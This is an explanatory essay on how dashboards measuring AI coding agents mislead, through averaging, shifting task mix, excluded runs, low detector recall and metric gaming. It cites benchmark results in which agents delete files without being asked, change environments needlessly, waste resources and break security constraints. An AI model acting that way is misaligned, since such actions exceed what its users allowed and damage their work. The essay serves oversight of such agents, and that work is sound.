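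The behavioural rate is a much better guide, but it can still give a different order. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more behavioural checks than Claude Opus 5 and had three fewer strict successes. (Each combination attempted each game once, so a difference of three could be chance.)

An average also weights every check equally. GPT-6 Astra's version of a restaurant game, *Diner Dasher*, passed all the source-level checks and all the behavioural checks of basic and optional features. But the player is supposed to serve customers by dragging with a mouse or finger, and dragging did nothing. A dashboard that averaged the checks would make this failure look like a small flaw in a good game.

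Even the strict rate can hide changes in individual tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 18 strict successes in Claude Code and 18 in Codex CLI, but only ten games succeeded in both. If a team switched harnesses, its dashboard would show no change, even though eight games that used to succeed would now fail and eight others would now succeed. Some of this is probably variation between runs, which the team could check by repeating the tasks in the old harness.

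### Averaging unlike harms

Do and colleagues average eleven measures of misbehaviour with equal weight. On their file-management tasks, two harnesses running GPT-5 have exactly the same average.

| Measure | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested deletion of files | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Unneeded changes to the environment | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Excessive use of resources | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Changes to code or documentation the user supplied | 25.0% | 38.0% |
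| Task not done | 26.5% | 8.5% |
| Average of the other six measures | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| **Average of all eleven** | **11.91%** | **11.91%** |

A team with irreplaceable files in its repository would care most about deletions, while a team whose agents share a server might care more about environment changes. Doubling the weight on deletions gives OpenHands the lower overall rate (12.3% against 12.9%), while doubling the weight on environment changes gives smolagents the lower rate (11.0% against 11.8%). The published rates are consistent with 200 tasks per harness, in which case smolagents made 48 deletions and 2 environment changes, and OpenHands made 33 and 20. The gap in deletions might be partly luck, but the gap in environment changes is too large for that.

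Averaging can also make an agent look better behaved when it completes less work. In another experiment, Do and colleagues gave smolagents, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, five specialised editing and search tools. The average of the eleven measures improved from 12.8% to 10.5%, even though one of them, the share of tasks the agent failed to do, rose from 32.1% to 52.6%. Falls in the other measures outweighed that rise. Do and colleagues think the agent had too many tools to choose from and sometimes picked the wrong one.

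Measuring things that agents rarely do also lowers the average, which makes the dashboard look better. When Claude Code ran or tested existing functions, its rates on the four measures of code editing were all zero, presumably because the job involved little editing. Its average over eleven measures was 19.0%, but it would be 29.8% without those four.

### Weighting by frequency

A pooled rate gives the most weight to whatever occurs most often. In ANCHOR, three of the ten categories (workflow, scope of changes and testing) contain 1,560 of the 2,836 constraints, or 55.0%. Environment, dependencies and security together contain 168, or 5.9%. Zhu and colleagues caution that these shares reflect how they chose tasks and generated constraints, and are not an estimate of what developers need.

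In ANCHOR, seven models met an average of about 58% of all constraints and 68.7% of security constraints. If an agent with those averages began to break every security constraint, its pooled rate would fall by only 1.2 points, because there are just 49 such constraints. A 6.4-point rise in its compliance with testing constraints would offset that drop entirely.

Zhu and colleagues suggest averaging the ten category rates as a possible complement but do not report the result. Their published category rates give an average of about 60%, so pooling makes these agents look slightly worse. The category average is more sensitive to failure in a small category, and a complete loss of security compliance would lower it by 6.9 points. However, it counts each security constraint almost 11 times as much as each testing constraint, so a few chance results in a small category can move the whole score.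 Reporting the security rate separately, with its 49 constraints as the denominator, would reveal a loss of security compliance without giving small categories extra weight in an overall score.

### A changing mix of work

An overall violation rate depends on which tasks the agents do as well as how well they do them. For example, a team might use an agent for both routine work, such as updating documentation, and risky work, such as changing a live database. After a quarter, the team might give the agent much more of the routine work and less of the risky work.

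| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Routine runs | 800 | 1,900 |
| Routine runs with a violation | 8 (1%) | 38 (2%) |
| Risky runs | 200 | 100 |
| Risky runs with a violation | 40 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| All runs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **All runs with a violation** | **48 (4.8%)** | **68 (3.4%)** |

The agent broke rules more often in both risky and other runs, and total violations rose from 48 to 68. But the overall violation rate fell from 4.8% to 3.4%, because the share of runs that were risky fell from 20% to 5%. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

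The team can separate the two effects by holding one fixed and recalculating the rate. If the agent had kept its first-quarter rates on the second quarter's mix of work, the overall rate would have been 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. The change in mix therefore lowered the rate by 2.85 percentage points, and the agent's worse behaviour raised it by 1.45, for a net fall of 1.4. Applying the second-quarter rates to the first quarter's mix gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, compared with the first quarter's 4.8%. This last comparison belongs on a dashboard because it holds the mix of work constant.

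The headline rate fell because the average run was less likely to contain a violation, and moving risky work back to people may have been sensible. But it would be wrong to conclude that the agent had become safer and then return the risky work to it.

The correction works only if someone has sorted the runs into suitable groups. If the risky group shifted from easy database changes to hard ones, the same problem would arise within that group, and the table would not show it.

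### Runs missing from the denominator

Dashboards often leave out runs that crashed or timed out because they have no finished result to score. Zhang and colleagues showed how much these omissions can matter by limiting the number of turns DeepSeek-V4-Flash could take in Claude Code. The harness stopped any run that reached the limit, often before the agent had delivered a game.

| Turn limit | Games evaluated | Strict successes | Share of evaluated games | Share of all 47 games |
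|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 70.0% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 32 | 13 | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| 120 | 47 | 18 | 38.3% | 38.3% |

The agent did best with the tightest limit, 30 turns, when measured by the share of evaluated games, but worst when measured by the share of all games. The games it finished within 30 turns were presumably among the easier ones, so the 70% describes a favourable selection. Zhang and colleagues use all 47 games for their main figure, which is the right choice for anyone who needs all 47 finished.

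Missing runs could be a more serious problem for violation rates. If an agent deletes a database and the program it is working on then crashes, the run may produce no result to score, and a dashboard that drops such runs omits the violation. Long and complicated runs are more likely to hit a time limit and also give an agent more opportunities to do damage.

Individual checks can disappear in the same way. In GameASG-Bench, a behavioural check may return "not applicable", which removes it from the pass rate. Zhang and colleagues note that their software does not prevent a required check from returning that result.

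### Violations that nobody detects

Every violation rate on a dashboard is a rate of detected violations. A detector's recall is the share of real violations that it catches. If the recall is 40% and the detector raises no false alarms, the second quarter's 3.4% corresponds to a true rate of

3.4% / 0.40 = 8.5%,

or 170 runs with a violation, of which the team knows about 68.

False alarms push the other way. If r is the recall, f is the share of clean runs that the detector wrongly flags, and p is the true rate, then

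reported rate = r · p + f · (1 − p), so p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

With r = 40% and f = 1%, a reported violation rate of 3.4% corresponds to a true rate of about 6.2%. When violations are rare, false alarms make up a noticeable part of the reported rate even if f is small.

A change in the detector's recall can also create a false trend. Suppose the detector caught 80% of violations in the first quarter, but only 40% after a harness update renamed some commands. The reported rates of 4.8% and 3.4% would then correspond to true rates of 6.0% and 8.5%. A manager would see the violation rate fall by 1.4 points in a quarter when it had actually risen by 2.5 points.

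Studies of LLM judges usually report agreement with people, which does not determine recall. Do and colleagues had people label 200 runs and found that their judge agreed with the majority on 92.5% of decisions about environment changes, or all but 15. If 20 of the 200 runs contained such a change, the judge's recall could be anywhere from 25%, if all 15 disagreements were missed violations, to 100%, if all 15 were false alarms. Readers can correct the reported violation rate only if the evaluator publishes missed violations and false alarms separately.

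The most direct way to estimate recall is to have people read a random sample of runs the detector did not flag. Teams tend to review only the flagged runs, which can reveal false alarms but not missed violations. Planting known violations, as He and colleagues did when they tested their checks of repository norms, takes less work but measures recall only on the kinds of violation someone thought to plant.

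### Measures that become targets

When people believe a number affects their standing, they have a reason to change it deliberately. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In 2026, for example, several large companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies pay for AI by the token.

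A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered roughly 85,000 staff. Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) describes a similar leaderboard at Disney, which ranked about 4,800 technology workers and set goals for them.

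Amazon's case is the best documented. In May, the Financial Times reported that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard called KiroRank. Roytburg writes that Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

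Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May. In Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, a spokesperson calls it an informal dashboard that was never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. The reports that people padded their numbers come mostly from unnamed employees. They are good evidence that it happened, and Amazon's senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that the dashboard had created extra costs, but nobody has published figures on how many people did it.

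Token counts would be a poor measure of output even if nobody gamed them. In GameASG-Bench, GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of 55,500 tokens per game and had 26 strict successes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 203,600 and had 18. An agent that repeats a failing command without making progress, a failure Do and colleagues call resource exhaustion, would improve its user's position on a token leaderboard.

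*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that costs had turned many companies against tokenmaxxing by the summer. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April, and Microsoft gave each division a token budget from July. On 27 October, Amazon published guidelines warning its engineers that using more tokens does not amount to delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Infobae finds it striking that the guidelines call usage metrics fundamentally flawed and then explain why Amazon will keep using them. These positions can be consistent, because a token count is a good measure of what a company is spending.

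To measure productivity, Amazon now looks at product launches and successful changes to live software, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. These measures are closer to what a company wants and harder to inflate with pointless tasks. But they still measure output, so they reveal a rule violation only if it makes a launch or a change fail.

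A violation rate is just as vulnerable if it becomes a target. Suppose a manager in the invented team has to reduce the first quarter's violation rate of 4.8%. Adding 1,000 trivial runs with no violations would halve the rate to 2.4% without preventing any of the 48 violations. The manager could also reclassify failed runs as technical errors and exclude them, or leave a broken detector unrepaired. Public benchmarks have a related weakness. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research at Amazon Web Services which found that settings such as time limits and network bandwidth can shift an agent's score by 5 to 10 points, regardless of the model's ability.

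### An example report

The report below covers the invented team's second quarter. The team started 2,100 runs and could score 2,000 of them. Before each run, it classified the task as routine or risky. People later confirmed every violation that the detector flagged. They also read all 70 unflagged risky runs and a random 250 of the 1,862 unflagged routine runs.

| | Routine | Risky | All |
|---|---|---|---|
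| Runs started | 1,940 | 160 | 2,100 |
| Excluded (timed out or log lost) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Runs scored | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Completed, no violation detected | 1,600 | 45 | 1,645 |
| Completed, violation detected | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| Not completed, no violation detected | 262 | 25 | 287 |
| Not completed, violation detected | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Detected violation rate** | **2.0%** | **30.0%** | **3.4%** |
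| Detected violation rate, previous quarter | 1.0% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| Detected rate on the previous quarter's mix | – | – | 7.6% |
| Worst violation: untidy or unreported work | 36 | 17 | 53 |
| Worst violation: unauthorised but reversible change | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Worst violation: data lost or secret exposed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unflagged runs that people read | 250 | 70 | 320 |
| Violations they found in those runs | 11 | 20 | 31 |
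| Estimated recall of the detector | 32% | 60% | 40% |
| Estimated true violation rate | 6.3% | 50.0% | 8.5% |

Compliance is scored per run, so passing many checks does not offset breaking a rule. The severity rows list three runs that lost data or exposed a secret. These are 0.15% of the scored runs, too few to noticeably change any overall rate.

The excluded runs also matter because they make up 2% of the team's routine runs but 38% of its risky ones. The detected violation rate for risky work would be 19% (30 of 160) if none of the 60 excluded risky runs contained a detectable violation, and 56% (90 of 160) if all of them did. A manager who saw this row would probably want the logging repaired before drawing any conclusion about risky work.

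The team found 11 violations in a sample of 250 unflagged routine runs, which suggests about 82 in all 1,862. The detector caught another 38, for a total of about 120, so its estimated recall for routine runs is 38/120, or 32%. Because the sample is small, the true violation rate for all runs could be anywhere from about 6.7% to 11.6% (95% interval). These estimates also assume that the people reading the runs miss no violations.

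#### What the report costs

The rows for counts, exclusions and the two kinds of work take little effort to fill in, because a harness that keeps logs already records most of the information. But someone has to classify each task before the agent starts. If they did it afterwards, they would be tempted to call a run "risky" because it had gone wrong, which would make the rate for routine tasks look better than it was.

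Human review takes most of the effort. Reading the 68 flagged runs and the 320 unflagged ones at 15 minutes each takes 97 hours a quarter, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time. If every run took an hour, as long trajectories easily could, the total would be 388 hours. Halving the width of the interval for routine runs would require a sample about four times as large, and reading the extra 750 runs at 15 minutes each would add 188 hours.

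The team also has to store complete trajectories, which need protection because they may contain customer data or passwords. It has to measure recall again whenever the detector, model or harness changes. If it revises a definition of severity, it must either rescore old runs or accept that old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

A smaller team could start with only the flagged runs, which take 17 hours to read and provide the data for the severity rows. It could then review 50 unflagged runs, preferably risky ones, which would take about 12 more hours. A sample this small would give only a rough estimate of recall, but the team would probably notice if the detector missed most violations in risky work.
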